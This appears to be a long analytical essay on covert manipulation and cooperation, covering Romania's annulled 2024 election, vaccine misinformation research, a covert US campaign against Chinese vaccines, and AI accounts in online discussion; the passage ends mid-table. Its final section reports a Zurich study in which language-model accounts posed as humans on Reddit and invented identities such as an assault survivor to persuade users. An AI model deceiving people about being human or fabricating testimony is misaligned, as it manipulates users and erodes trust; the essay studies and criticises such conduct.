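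The largest network is the hardest to attribute. A company that sells fake engagement posted the comments, and TikTok could not establish who had paid it or where that customer was. A company running accounts from Turkey could work for a Romanian businessman as easily as for a Russian agency. OSW's *Romania* (2024) quotes the court as blaming Georgescu himself for using digital technologies that were not transparent and broke the electoral code. The court could be right about that whether or not a foreign state also helped him.

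### Could they have changed the result?

Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third, out of roughly 9.2 million votes. He would have missed the run-off only if he had fallen behind both Lasconi and Ciolacu. That would have happened if about 350,000 of his voters, or one in six, had stayed at home. It would also have happened if about 233,000, or one in nine, had switched to Lasconi and Ciolacu in almost equal numbers.

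Even if the covert campaign had reached all of TikTok's about 8.1 million users in Romania, and all were old enough to vote, it would have needed to win over at least one in 35 of them. In the American experiment that removed posts from untrustworthy sources, researchers could have detected an effect of roughly that size on most beliefs and found none. The American results are a weak guide to what happened in Romania, because most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump and Biden in 2020, while few Romanians had any opinion about Georgescu a month before the election. A candidate nobody has heard of can gain a lot just by becoming visible.

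Changing who came second would have taken far fewer votes. Suppose that one in 500 of Georgescu's supporters, about 4,200 people, would have voted for Ciolacu if they had never come across the covert campaign. If nobody else had voted differently, Ciolacu, rather than Lasconi, would have faced Georgescu in the run-off. So a campaign too weak to put Georgescu in first place could easily have decided who his opponent was, possibly without anyone intending it.

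DFRLab, a research group that investigates online manipulation, found that engagement with Georgescu spiked on Telegram and TikTok before the vote. Fake accounts may have caused the spike, but so may real people who discovered him and liked what they heard. The court treated the missing advertising labels as further evidence of manipulation. An unlabelled video breaks the law, but that doesn't show it changed votes, because its viewers may have already agreed with it or voted for someone else.

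Discontent with the main parties is the most obvious rival explanation. The Social Democrats and National Liberals had governed together, and their candidates won only 28 percent of the vote between them. But discontent doesn't explain why so many voters chose Georgescu over Simion, an established nationalist who came fourth with 14 percent. Both explanations could be partly right. Unhappy voters may have been looking for an outsider when TikTok showed them Georgescu. The covert accounts would then have influenced which outsider they chose without creating the demand for one.

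The new election supports the view that this demand was real. Simion won 41 percent in May, slightly more than the 37 percent he and Georgescu together won in November. But the May result doesn't show how people would have voted in November without the covert accounts. Some voters may have chosen Simion to protest against the annulment, and six months of argument about Georgescu had made the nationalist cause much better known.

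Estimating how the covert posts affected the vote would require knowing who saw them and how those people would have voted otherwise. Platform records could help show who saw the posts, if TikTok identified every covert account correctly. But the ballot is secret, and nobody randomly assigned which voters saw the posts.

### Arguments over the annulment

Those who defend the court can argue that rules on advertising and spending are useless if a candidate can break them and keep what he has won, since a fine means little to someone who has become president. If judges also had to prove that a covert campaign had changed enough votes to alter the result, they could almost never annul an election, because that proof is practically impossible to obtain. The court also acted before anyone had taken office, when an annulment was less disruptive than it would have been later.

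Much of the criticism concerns how the court reached its decision. Four days before the annulment, the same judges had declined to annul the first round, and Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) calls the reversal "extreme and deeply concerning". The notes had become public in the meantime, but Romania's defence council had met to discuss the matter on 28 November, before the court's first ruling. The court reopened the case on its own initiative and had only two days to assess the intelligence services' allegations. It reasoned that Georgescu's budget of zero was suspicious because campaigns are known to be expensive. That is a good reason to investigate a candidate, but many people would expect the investigation to come before the penalty.

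The annulment also cancelled the votes for other candidates, including those that had put Lasconi in the run-off. According to *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025), the court extended the sitting president's term too, which kept him in office for several weeks after his original mandate ran out.

Politicians' reactions are poor evidence of who was right, because most of them had something to gain. European Interest reported that Ciolacu, who had come third and whose party got another chance, called annulment "the only correct solution". The National Liberals, whose candidate had also lost, considered it necessary. Georgescu, AUR and another far-right party, S.O.S., saw it as a judicial coup but called for an end to street protests, according to PISM.

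The Council of Europe's legal advisers, the Venice Commission, set out general standards for such cases in the *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). It accepts that courts need the power to annul elections, but only in very exceptional circumstances and as a last resort. Its recommendations bear on Romania in several ways:

- Courts should annul an election on their own initiative only in exceptional circumstances, and the law should regulate this power clearly, according to the Venice Commission.
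- A court should not rely solely on classified information, and should clearly identify the violations and the evidence, as Radio Romania International's *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections* (2025) reports.
- People should be able to challenge a result because of what private parties did, including through social media, and not only because of what the state did.

The last of these means that online manipulation can justify an annulment in principle. *Conditions and legal standards*, a summary of the report, quotes a European code under which appeal bodies must be able to annul an election if irregularities "may have affected the outcome". This requires much less proof than showing that they did. In Romania, fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so almost any serious irregularity might have affected the outcome. In a race that close, the test does little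 to stop a court from annulling a vote needlessly, so preventing that depends mostly on the other safeguards.

APADOR-CH, a Romanian human rights group, concluded from the report that the annulment had violated several democratic standards (APADOR-CH's *Venice Commission*). This is the group's own judgement, as the Venice Commission did not examine the facts of the Romanian case or the court's decision, according to the official press release, Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards* (2025). Still, the Commission's advice on classified information and on courts acting without a request closely fits what had happened in Bucharest seven weeks earlier. The notes were no longer classified when the court relied on them, but the public still couldn't examine most of the evidence behind them.

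### The investigations in late 2026

On 17 December 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. The Commission is investigating whether TikTok did enough to stop people from manipulating its recommendations, and how it handled political advertising and other paid political content, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024).

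Almost two years later, the case was still open. In October 2026, a Commission spokesman said it was asking TikTok for a considerable amount of information and evidence, and that the company could face a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover (DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026)). He added that the Commission was not trying to decide who should have won. In November, the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok on a separate matter, how its feed can trap people in "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness or body image.

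The Commission needed two years even though it could demand data from TikTok, so nobody could have established much by the time Romania's judges ruled. The judges could not have waited that long, because the run-off was due in two days.

Georgescu faces three criminal cases and denies wrongdoing in all of them. The most serious case concerns the days after the annulment. Prosecutors accuse him and Horațiu Potra, a mercenary leader, of discussing a plan for people with military training to turn protests in Bucharest violent (Mediafax, *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins*, 2026). Romania's High Court let the case proceed in August 2026 (Dumitrescu, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*, 2026). The trial of the two men and 20 other defendants opened on 9 September.

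He is also on trial for promoting Romania's fascist leaders of the 1930s, which is a crime there. In the third case, prosecutors indicted him in November 2026 over an alleged €1.1 million fraud. They say he and two other men took the money from a businessman by promising access to foreign credit, as reported in the Associated Press' *Romanian appeals court orders pro-Russian figure detained for 30 days* (2026). He spent about two months in custody before a court moved him to house arrest on 23 November, according to The Straits Times' *Former Romanian presidency frontrunner given house arrest pending trial* (2026). He calls this case "politically fabricated".

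A conviction on any of these charges would damage Georgescu's reputation, and proof of a planned attack on public order would also be serious. But neither would show who paid for the TikTok comments or how many votes they won him. His supporters may also see the prosecutions as more of the same treatment, especially since the most serious case concerns events after the annulment and so can't justify it.

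### Why both choices cost legitimacy

People accept defeat more readily if they trust the result. In Romania, the authorities had credibly alleged manipulation but could not measure its effect on the vote, so whatever the court did, one side would have a reasonable complaint that nobody could refute.

Suppose a neutral observer thought there was a 20 percent chance that the covert campaign had put Georgescu in the run-off. Letting the result stand would then carry a 20 percent risk that a deception had decided who could become president, while annulling it would carry an 80 percent risk of cancelling a choice voters would have made anyway. Better evidence would normally move the observer's estimate towards 0 or 100 percent and bring the two sides closer together. Without it, Georgescu's supporters could go on believing that the covert campaign had made no difference, while his opponents could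 go on believing that it had put him in the run-off.

A new election can repair some of this damage, because voters who sincerely supported a candidate can vote for him again. If Georgescu had stood in May and won, it would have been much harder to dismiss him as a product of fake accounts. If he had lost, his supporters would at least have had a fair chance. By barring him, the authorities removed the main advantage of annulment over disqualifying a candidate. They may have had good legal reasons, but people who had voted for him in November could not find out whether he would have won.

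The Venice Commission warned that annulments can weaken trust and reduce turnout, writing that "the voters must trust that their vote is final" (JURIST, *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections*, 2025). In Romania, turnout held at about 53 percent in both first rounds and rose to nearly 65 percent in the May run-off. But turnout is a poor measure of trust, since people who believe judges stole an election from them have a strong reason to vote in the next one.

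Annulment also creates an opportunity for sabotage. If courts cancel elections whenever they find a coordinated network behind the winner, someone who expects to lose can buy fake comments supporting the favourite and wait for investigators to find them. TikTok never learned who had paid for the 27,217 accounts, so it could not have known whether the buyer wanted to help the candidate or harm him. But if courts never annul an election over online manipulation, a candidate can buy the same comments for himself and keep any advantage they bring. A court could reduce both risks by requiring proof of who ordered a manipulation campaign, but in Romania investigators found that the hardest part to establish.

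## Misleading content and vaccination

In a close election, a deception that sways very few voters can change the result. Vaccination can have a similar threshold, because an infectious disease dies out once enough people are immune. Most of the earlier cases involved forged signals, such as faked contributions, that mislead people about what others are doing. False stories about side effects instead make getting vaccinated, the cooperative choice, look riskier than it is.

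### Protection as a shared good

Vaccination protects the person who gets it, but it is also partly a form of cooperation because it makes them less likely to infect others, including babies too young for the vaccine and people whose immune systems are too weak for it. When almost everyone else is immune, a person's risk of infection is small, so they may prefer to skip the vaccine and rely on other people's immunity. If enough people do this, too few will be immune to protect the rest.

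The coverage needed to prevent this depends on two numbers. *R*₀ is how many people one infected person would infect, on average, if nobody were immune. *E* is the vaccine's effectiveness at stopping people from catching the disease and passing it on. If a share *v* of the population has had the vaccine, each case leads to this many new ones:

*R*₀ × (1 − *E* × *v*)

An outbreak shrinks if this number is below 1, which requires

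*v* > (1 − 1/*R*₀) / *E*

Estimates of *R*₀ for measles usually range from 12 to 18, and two doses of the vaccine are about 97 percent effective. If *R*₀ is 15, the vaccination threshold is (1 − 1/15) / 0.97, or about 96 percent.

A fall of two percentage points in coverage can therefore matter a lot. At 97 percent coverage, each measles case leads to 0.89 new ones, and an outbreak that starts with one infected traveller ends after about nine cases on average. At 95 percent, each case leads to 1.18 new ones, so the outbreak can keep growing. The same fall matters less far from the threshold. If coverage drops from 80 to 78 percent, the number of new cases per case rises from 3.4 to 3.7, but a large outbreak is likely either way.

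The formula assumes that people mix evenly, but families who refuse vaccines often live near each other or use the same schools. A country with 97 percent coverage can therefore still have a town with 80 percent. A false claim may do more harm if it leads to refusals in one close-knit community than if it leads to the same number spread across a country.

Covid-19 fits this account less well, because its vaccines only partly blocked transmission and this protection faded. If a vaccine stops 60 percent of transmission and each case would otherwise infect five people, the formula gives a threshold of 133 percent, so even vaccinating everyone would not stop the disease. Vaccination still made severe illness less likely, which kept hospital beds free for other people. This shared benefit grew with each vaccination instead of depending on a threshold.

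### What false claims do to people's intentions

In September 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was widely available, Sahil Loomba and colleagues asked 8,000 people in Britain and the United States whether they would accept one. In each country, 3,000 people then saw false or misleading posts that had circulated widely that summer, and 1,000 saw accurate information instead. Dunning's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* reports that 54.1 percent of the British participants and 42.5 percent of the Americans said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine before seeing the posts. The misleading posts reduced these shares by 6.2 and 6.4 percentage points, respectively. Posts that sounded scientific were more strongly associated with the decline.

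Researchers estimated at the time that at least 55 percent of people had to accept a vaccine to stop outbreaks from growing, so a six-point fall looked alarming. By the formula, 55 percent is enough only if *R*₀ is about 2.2 and the vaccine blocks all transmission. Covid-19 vaccines didn't block all transmission, so the experiment doesn't show that misinformation pushed either country below a threshold it would otherwise have reached.

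The fall also includes people who only moved from "definitely" to leaning towards yes, and who might still have had the vaccine. Heidi Larson, who led the study, acknowledged that a survey can't reproduce the experience of using social media, where people can scroll past a post without reading it.

Other experiments have found weaker effects. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which a single piece of true or false information did not significantly change people's willingness to have a Covid-19 vaccine. Loomba and colleagues showed people five posts, which may partly explain the difference.

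Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) review the wider research in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. They conclude that misinformation typically has very large effects on people's beliefs but much smaller effects on their attitudes and intentions. It is therefore risky to infer from a widespread false belief that many people will refuse a vaccine.

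### Effect per view times number of views

A very persuasive post does little harm if hardly anyone sees it. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined persuasion and reach in one estimate. They first showed thousands of people the headlines of 130 stories about Covid-19 vaccines and measured how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated. Other people rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), one quality reliably predicted a headline's effect: how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful.

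The researchers used this pattern to predict the effects of 13,206 vaccine-related links that Facebook users saw widely between January and March 2021. They then combined the predictions with Facebook's data on views. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

average effect per user = (the sum, over all links, of views × effect per view) / number of users

A summary by CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, gives enough figures to check the result for falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged. These had 8.7 million views, and false claims lowered the intention to vaccinate by about 1.5 percentage points in the experiments. Facebook had roughly 233 million users in the United States, so the average effect should be about

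8.7 million × 1.5 / 233 million = 0.06 points

This is close to the published estimate of 0.05 points. The estimate for content that suggested the vaccines were harmful but that fact-checkers had not flagged was 2.28 points, or 46 times as much. People viewed such stories hundreds of millions of times. If each view had an effect of one point, about 530 million views would produce the 2.28-point effect.

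The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story whose headline reported that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a Covid-19 vaccination. It had 54.9 million views, over six times as many as all the flagged falsehoods combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened the article. Even if the headline was a third as persuasive per view as a typical false claim, it would have had about twice the total effect of everything fact-checkers flagged.

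Two assumptions could make the estimate of 2.28 points too high. The simple sum assumes that the tenth worrying headline a person sees has the same effect as the first. It also assumes that a headline in a busy feed affects people as much as one they are asked to read in a survey. Both assumptions apply to flagged and unflagged content, so they cast more doubt on the total harm than on the ratio of 46.

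Facebook shows posts to fewer people once fact-checkers have rated them false, so the flagged content may have had few views partly because it was flagged. The ratio therefore doesn't show that platforms can safely stop checking facts.

The stories counted in the ratio were not all lies. Some that put people off vaccination were accurate reports of rare side effects, and a newspaper can publish a misleading headline to attract readers without intending to deceive anyone about vaccines. Fact-checkers may have been right not to flag many of these stories. The experiment that removed untrustworthy sources from people's feeds would also have left most such stories from major newspapers in place.

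Accurate information can also influence many people even when its average effect is small. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions* (2022) analyses experiments on advertising campaigns that promoted Covid-19 vaccines. The advertisements raised the share of favourable survey answers by only 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7 percent, but they reached so many people that the researchers estimate they influenced about 11.6 million. This estimate is based on survey answers, which are easier to change than whether someone gets vaccinated.

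### From intention to vaccination

In an exploratory analysis, Allen and colleagues estimated that up to 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical content. A fall of 2.28 percentage points in vaccination intentions among 233 million users means that about 5.3 million fewer people intended to be vaccinated. For the estimate to reach 3 million, more than half of those people must have remained unvaccinated.

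Newer evidence from England suggests that this may be too high. Whitaker, Elliott and colleagues (2026) compared people's survey answers with their later health records in *Profiling vaccine attitudes and subsequent uptake in 1·1 million people in England*. They counted people as hesitant if they had refused a Covid-19 vaccine, planned to refuse one or had not decided. Of 24,229 hesitant people who let the researchers see their records, 65 percent later had at least one dose.

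If Americans had behaved the same way, 35 percent of the 5.3 million, or about 1.9 million people, would have stayed unvaccinated. This comparison is rough because the two countries differed in many ways, and people who share their health records with researchers may trust medicine more than those who refuse.

Surveys in which people reported their own vaccinations show a similar shift. In Maciuszek, Polak and Stasiuk (2022), in *Declared Intention (Not) to Be Vaccinated against COVID-19, and Actual Behavior*, many of 918 Polish participants who had been undecided or opposed in February 2021 had had the vaccine by August. *Declared Intention to Vaccinate against COVID-19 and Actual Vaccination* gives the following figures for another group:

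| What people said beforehand | Share who later had the vaccine |
|---|---|
| Would have it | 96.5% |
| Undecided | 56% |
| Would not have it | 22% |

Saying no to a vaccine in a survey therefore predicts behaviour much less reliably than saying yes. A temporary refusal can still do harm, because someone who waits six months can catch the disease and infect others in the meantime.

How long people stay hesitant about a vaccine seems to depend on their reasons. In England, hesitancy peaked at 8 percent in early 2021 and fell to 1.1 percent a year later. O'Hare's *Insights into COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy could help future vaccine rollouts* reports that, among hesitant people who gave a reason, 41 percent worried about long-term health effects and 39 percent wanted to wait and see whether the vaccine worked. Such worries mostly faded, but people who distrusted the vaccine's developers, opposed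 vaccines in general or thought Covid-19 posed little risk to them were less likely to change their minds. A headline about a doctor's death may therefore delay more vaccinations than it prevents, while a campaign that makes people distrust a manufacturer could do more lasting damage.

Few studies measure the effect of misinformation on vaccination itself. *Media Exposure and Its Association With Vaccine Attitudes, Intentions, and Hesitancy*, a systematic review, covers 16 studies that surveyed people at a single point in time. One study, with 27,524 Europeans, linked newspapers and magazines to lower hesitancy. This may be because people who already trust official advice are more likely to read newspapers.

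Two studies that van der Linden and colleagues cite come closer to showing that false claims reduce vaccination. One found that news coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced childhood vaccination in Italy. It compared groups in a way that partly imitates an experiment, so it is the better evidence that a false claim can change what parents do. The other study followed 166 countries from 2000 to 2018. A one-point increase on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation was associated with a fall of two percentage points in the average vaccination rate. A fall of that size could take a country below the vaccination rate needed to prevent measles outbreaks. However, countries that foreign propagandists target may also have conflicts or failing health services that reduce vaccination.

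### A military campaign in the Philippines

In June 2024, Reuters reported that the US military had secretly tried to discredit Chinese medical aid during the pandemic. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. The accounts posed as Filipinos, and most were created in the summer of 2020. They attacked the quality of Chinese masks and test kits, and later of the vaccine made by the Chinese company Sinovac. A common slogan was Tagalog for "China is the virus". In other countries, the campaign told Muslims that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatin and so be forbidden to them. The campaign continued into 2021, and a senior US defence official acknowledged to Reuters that the military had disparaged the Chinese vaccine.

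The network of accounts was deceptive whether or not each post was true, because Filipinos who read the warnings had no way to know that a foreign military was behind them. The campaign also encouraged distrust of a vaccine manufacturer, the kind of objection that persisted longest in England. Sinovac's vaccine was the first available in the Philippines, so for several months many people who refused it would have had no alternative.

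Nobody has established how many people the campaign dissuaded. Vaccination in the Philippines was slow in the first half of 2021, but vaccines were also scarce, and a scandal over a dengue vaccine in 2017 had already damaged public confidence. Local research doesn't provide an estimate either. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a systematic review, includes a Philippine survey of 157 people who recalled discouraging information, but all of them had been vaccinated, so the survey could not have included anyone whom such information had stopped.

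The American campaign shows that a government may knowingly put another country's public health at risk to weaken a rival. Exposing the campaign may do further harm. Filipinos who learn that some warnings about vaccines came from a foreign military have good reason to be more suspicious of anonymous posts, but they may also become more suspicious of genuine health advice from abroad.

### Why accurate information is a shared good

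People can resist false claims by checking them, but as with faked reputations, each would rather leave the checking to others. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026) model this problem mathematically in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*. Their model applies to any group that must reach a threshold together to avoid a disaster, and they mention pandemics and climate change as examples.

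Each group has eight members, who start with 1 unit each and can pay 0.1 to contribute. If enough members contribute, the group is safe. If too few do, each member loses their unit with probability *r*, and contributors don't get their 0.1 back. Nobody knows in advance how many contributions the group needs, but members can pay to find out.

A contribution makes a difference only if the group would otherwise fall exactly one short. If the probability of this is *P*, contributing changes a member's expected payoff by

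*r* × *P* − 0.1

At a risk of 80 percent, a selfish member should contribute only if *P* is above 12.5 percent. Knowing the threshold helps them judge this, but it is never worth more than 0.1 to them, because without it they could contribute every time and waste at most the 0.1 they paid.

Groups succeeded more often when information cost 0.01 than when nobody could buy it, but less often when it cost 0.1. The information benefits the group more than it benefits one member, because a buyer who shares the threshold can coordinate everyone else's contributions. Once one member has bought the information, nobody else needs to, and at low levels of risk, buyers did worse than the people who relied on them.

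The researchers then put 100 artificial individuals into a network in which each had seven neighbours. Buyers told their neighbours the true threshold, and neighbours who acted on it could pass it on. The researchers also added sources that never contributed and told all their neighbours that the group needed no contributions. One source reduced the share of successful groups by 4 to 6 percentage points, and five reduced it by 14 to 16.

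Cooperation nearly collapsed when 20 of the 100 individuals were false sources and groups usually needed contributions from most of their members. Part of the damage came from those 20 never contributing, so the researchers also tested 20 individuals who stayed silent and never contributed.

| What the 20 individuals did | Share of groups that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Behaved like everyone else | 81% |
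| Contributed nothing and stayed silent | 41% |
| Contributed nothing and spread the false claim | 12% |

The false claim therefore accounted for 29 of the 69 points lost. Cooperation recovered after the researchers removed the false sources, but this took thousands of rounds in which individuals copied more successful neighbours. False sources did up to three times as much damage when they occupied the best-connected positions in an uneven network. Random errors in messages did not reduce success, because some made the threshold look too high and others too low.

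Buyers limited the damage because their true messages competed with the false ones. False information reached 35 percent of individuals when fewer than 5 percent were buyers, but only 6 percent when more than 15 percent were. People who check a claim and share the result therefore help protect those who never check. But easy access to other people's information gives everyone less reason to buy their own. In some versions of the model, the number of buyers fell considerably when messages could travel further.

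The model is more useful for explaining why checking is a shared good than for predicting what will happen in a real outbreak. Its individuals never learn to distrust a source that has misled them, which probably makes false claims look more powerful than they are. Those who act on information also follow a crude rule, contributing only if they hear that the group needs at least four contributors. The false claim in the model resembles a rumour that measles has disappeared and nobody needs the vaccine any more. A rumour that the vaccine is dangerous would instead change how much people think they lose by contributing, and the model does not include that effect.

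### Removing the sources

Platforms can try to remove false sources, as the researchers did in the model. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, examined how well this worked on Twitter, using false claims about cancer rather than vaccines. They took 81 claims that fact-checkers had rejected, such as that marijuana cures cancer, and collected about 268,000 possibly related American tweets from 2011 to 2021. They used software to identify the tweets that supported the claims, and Botometer, the disputed bot detector, to sort the accounts that posted them into bots and humans.

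Twitter introduced three kinds of measures during this period. The table shows the estimated change after each one began.

| Measure | Number of bots | Posts by bots | Human accounts and their posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing accounts and content (2017) | −84% | −98% | No significant change |
| Making suspicious content less visible (2018) | −87% | −86% | No significant change |
| Adding labels and context (2020) | −72% | No significant change | No significant change |

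Bots may be easier to deter because their owners lose interest once the accounts stop reaching people, whereas many humans post a false cure because they believe in it. But the estimated effect on bots is suspiciously large, since fewer than one bot in a hundred would have been left if the three falls in their number came one after another. Twitter also changed in other ways over these years, and the study did not compare it with a similar platform that lacked the measures.

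A third of the accounts that supported the false claims had no bot score, mostly because Twitter had suspended them or they no longer existed. These accounts probably include many of the bots that Twitter caught, and leaving them out could make the measures look either more or less effective than they were.

The results for humans are also less clear than Karami and colleagues suggest in calling the measures far less effective on people. The margin of error is so wide that removals could have halved the number of humans spreading the claims or increased it almost sixfold, so the study can't show that people ignored the measures. It also did not measure how many users saw the false claims or what they did about their health, so even a real fall in the number of bots might have changed few health decisions.

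## Covert AI accounts in online discussion

Most of the bots in the earlier cases did simple things, such as voting, leaving star ratings or repeating a claim. When a fake account had to argue with somebody, a person usually wrote the replies. Large language models can now write them, so one operator can hold thousands of conversations at once. Researchers have tested how well this works on a real forum, in small groups that had to reach agreement, and with a chatbot that had a hidden agenda.

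### Arguing with strangers on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Direct replies must challenge at least part of the post. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even slightly, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum depends on a modest kind of cooperation, in which strangers write careful arguments and posters consider them in good faith.

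Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from accounts that passed for people. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), names no authors. It describes the procedure:

1. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. It assigned each post at random to one of three treatments. "Generic" replies used only the post. "Personalised" replies also used the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. "Community aligned" replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas in the past.
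3. The models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

| Type of reply | Share that won a delta | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
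| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human | 3% | 2–3% |

The comparison among the AI treatments is the more reliable one because the software assigned them at random. Guessing people's personal details raised the success rate by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. Imitating the forum's past winners roughly halved it.

The comparison with humans is weaker. People choose which posts to answer, and the software had chosen posts that suited the models. Many human replies are also hasty, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the personalised replies did better than 99 percent of users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The AI accounts also had an advantage over honest users because they invented life stories to suit their arguments.

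The researchers also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had later been deleted. People who delete a post may have lost interest in the discussion and been unlikely to award a delta. The published rates imply about 70 deltas from the 478 remaining posts. If the deleted posts had produced none, the overall success rate would have been about 7 percent, still more than twice the human rate. The deletions could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

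A delta is also weak evidence of a lasting change of mind. Posters can easily give one even when they concede only a small point, and the draft doesn't report any later check on what they believed.

According to the draft, users never raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments, and it suggests from this that AI botnets could blend in easily. There are two reasons to be cautious about this inference. The forum's rules seem to discourage users from voicing such suspicions, since the moderators later had to explain that Rule 3 did not bar discussion of these accounts. Reddit had also removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms before the moderators disclosed them, and only 13 of the more than 30 accounts were still active by then.

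### Invented witnesses

*META*, the announcement by the CMV Mod Team (2025), lists identities the accounts claimed, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The researchers falsely told the models that users had consented to the study, so "do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns", as The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports.

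Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of them. Of these, 43 percent included a claim to an identity of some kind. About 65 percent appealed to personal experience and 75 percent to outside sources such as laws or research, but only 4 percent to formal qualifications. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human replies made no claim to authority.

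Some of the other figures are less informative than they look. The model labelled 46 percent of comments as targeting the reader's identity, but that label also covers mentions of groups such as "teenagers" and "American tourists". The forum requires direct replies to disagree with the poster, yet Jaidka and Ahmed treat the AI accounts' 93 percent rate of disagreement as distinctive. Their figures for humans come from other studies, not from the same discussions.

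They also don't report whether comments with an invented identity won more deltas, so it is unclear how much the lies helped. Such lies could still damage a forum that relies on testimony. Someone using AI accounts can invent convincing personal stories for any side of an argument. Readers can check a cited law, but they usually have to take a stranger's word about an assault or a hospital stay.

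### The forum's response

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators filed an ethics complaint and said they would have refused permission.

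The university formally warned the lead researcher. It also told the moderators that the risks were minimal, that the insights were important, and that it had no power to prevent publication. The researchers had not followed recommendations from the ethics committee (Retraction Watch, *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*). A spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's assessments were not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

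Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the remaining accounts and improved its detection software, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The researchers then decided not to publish, so the short draft remains the main source for their results.

The researchers reasonably argued that laboratory studies can't show how people react in ordinary discussion, because participants know someone is observing them. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without deceiving anyone. That design is much more ethical, but it can't show whether someone in a live discussion would change their mind.

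Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Such a loss of trust is probably the most important potential harm to cooperation, and the experiment was not designed to measure it.

### Awards from a bot

A later experiment on Reddit tested a much milder form of influence. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave users a symbolic award worth one dollar to see whether it would change their behavior and whether any change would spread to others. The award came either from an account that looked human or from one whose message began "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that their post had won a lottery.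 The experiment had nine conditions, including a control group that received nothing, and covered 2,442 cases, all in forums on general topics.

People were more likely to send a private reply to the apparent human than to the bot. But none of the awards made them post more over the next 12 hours. Those who won the bot's lottery posted less than the control group, wrote fewer words and used a less positive tone. People whom the apparent human had praised for their integrity got more votes on their posts.

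These last results could easily be due to chance. The study compared eight kinds of award with no award on nine outcomes, which makes 72 comparisons. Even if awards had no effect, we would expect three or four of these comparisons to reach the usual level of statistical significance, and four did. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for this but reported uncorrected figures. They acknowledge that the benefit of moral praise disappears under stricter tests.

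The experiment therefore gives no reliable evidence that behaviour spread from the bot to the users, or from the users to others. It could have missed small effects, because activity on Reddit varies so much from day to day. An earlier Reddit experiment with anonymous awards and about three times as many people found that awards encouraged people to contribute. The bot's messages were also limited to 100 characters, which left little room for an argument.

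### When some members of a group are AI agents

The accounts in both Reddit experiments approached people one at a time. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when AI agents are ordinary members of a group that has to agree. Each group had 24 members, who all saw the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, software paired the members at random. Each partner wrote one English sentence describing the figure, then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were.

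People earned more money for higher scores, so everyone benefited from agreeing and nobody had a reason to prefer a particular description. The human players came from Chinese universities and knew that some partners might be AI, but not which ones or how many.

To measure similarity, the researchers used software that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors **u** and **v**,

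similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The similarity score is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A group's agreement is the average similarity between its members' final descriptions, adjusted for differences in personal style.

| AI agents | Humans | Final agreement | Change from the all-human group |
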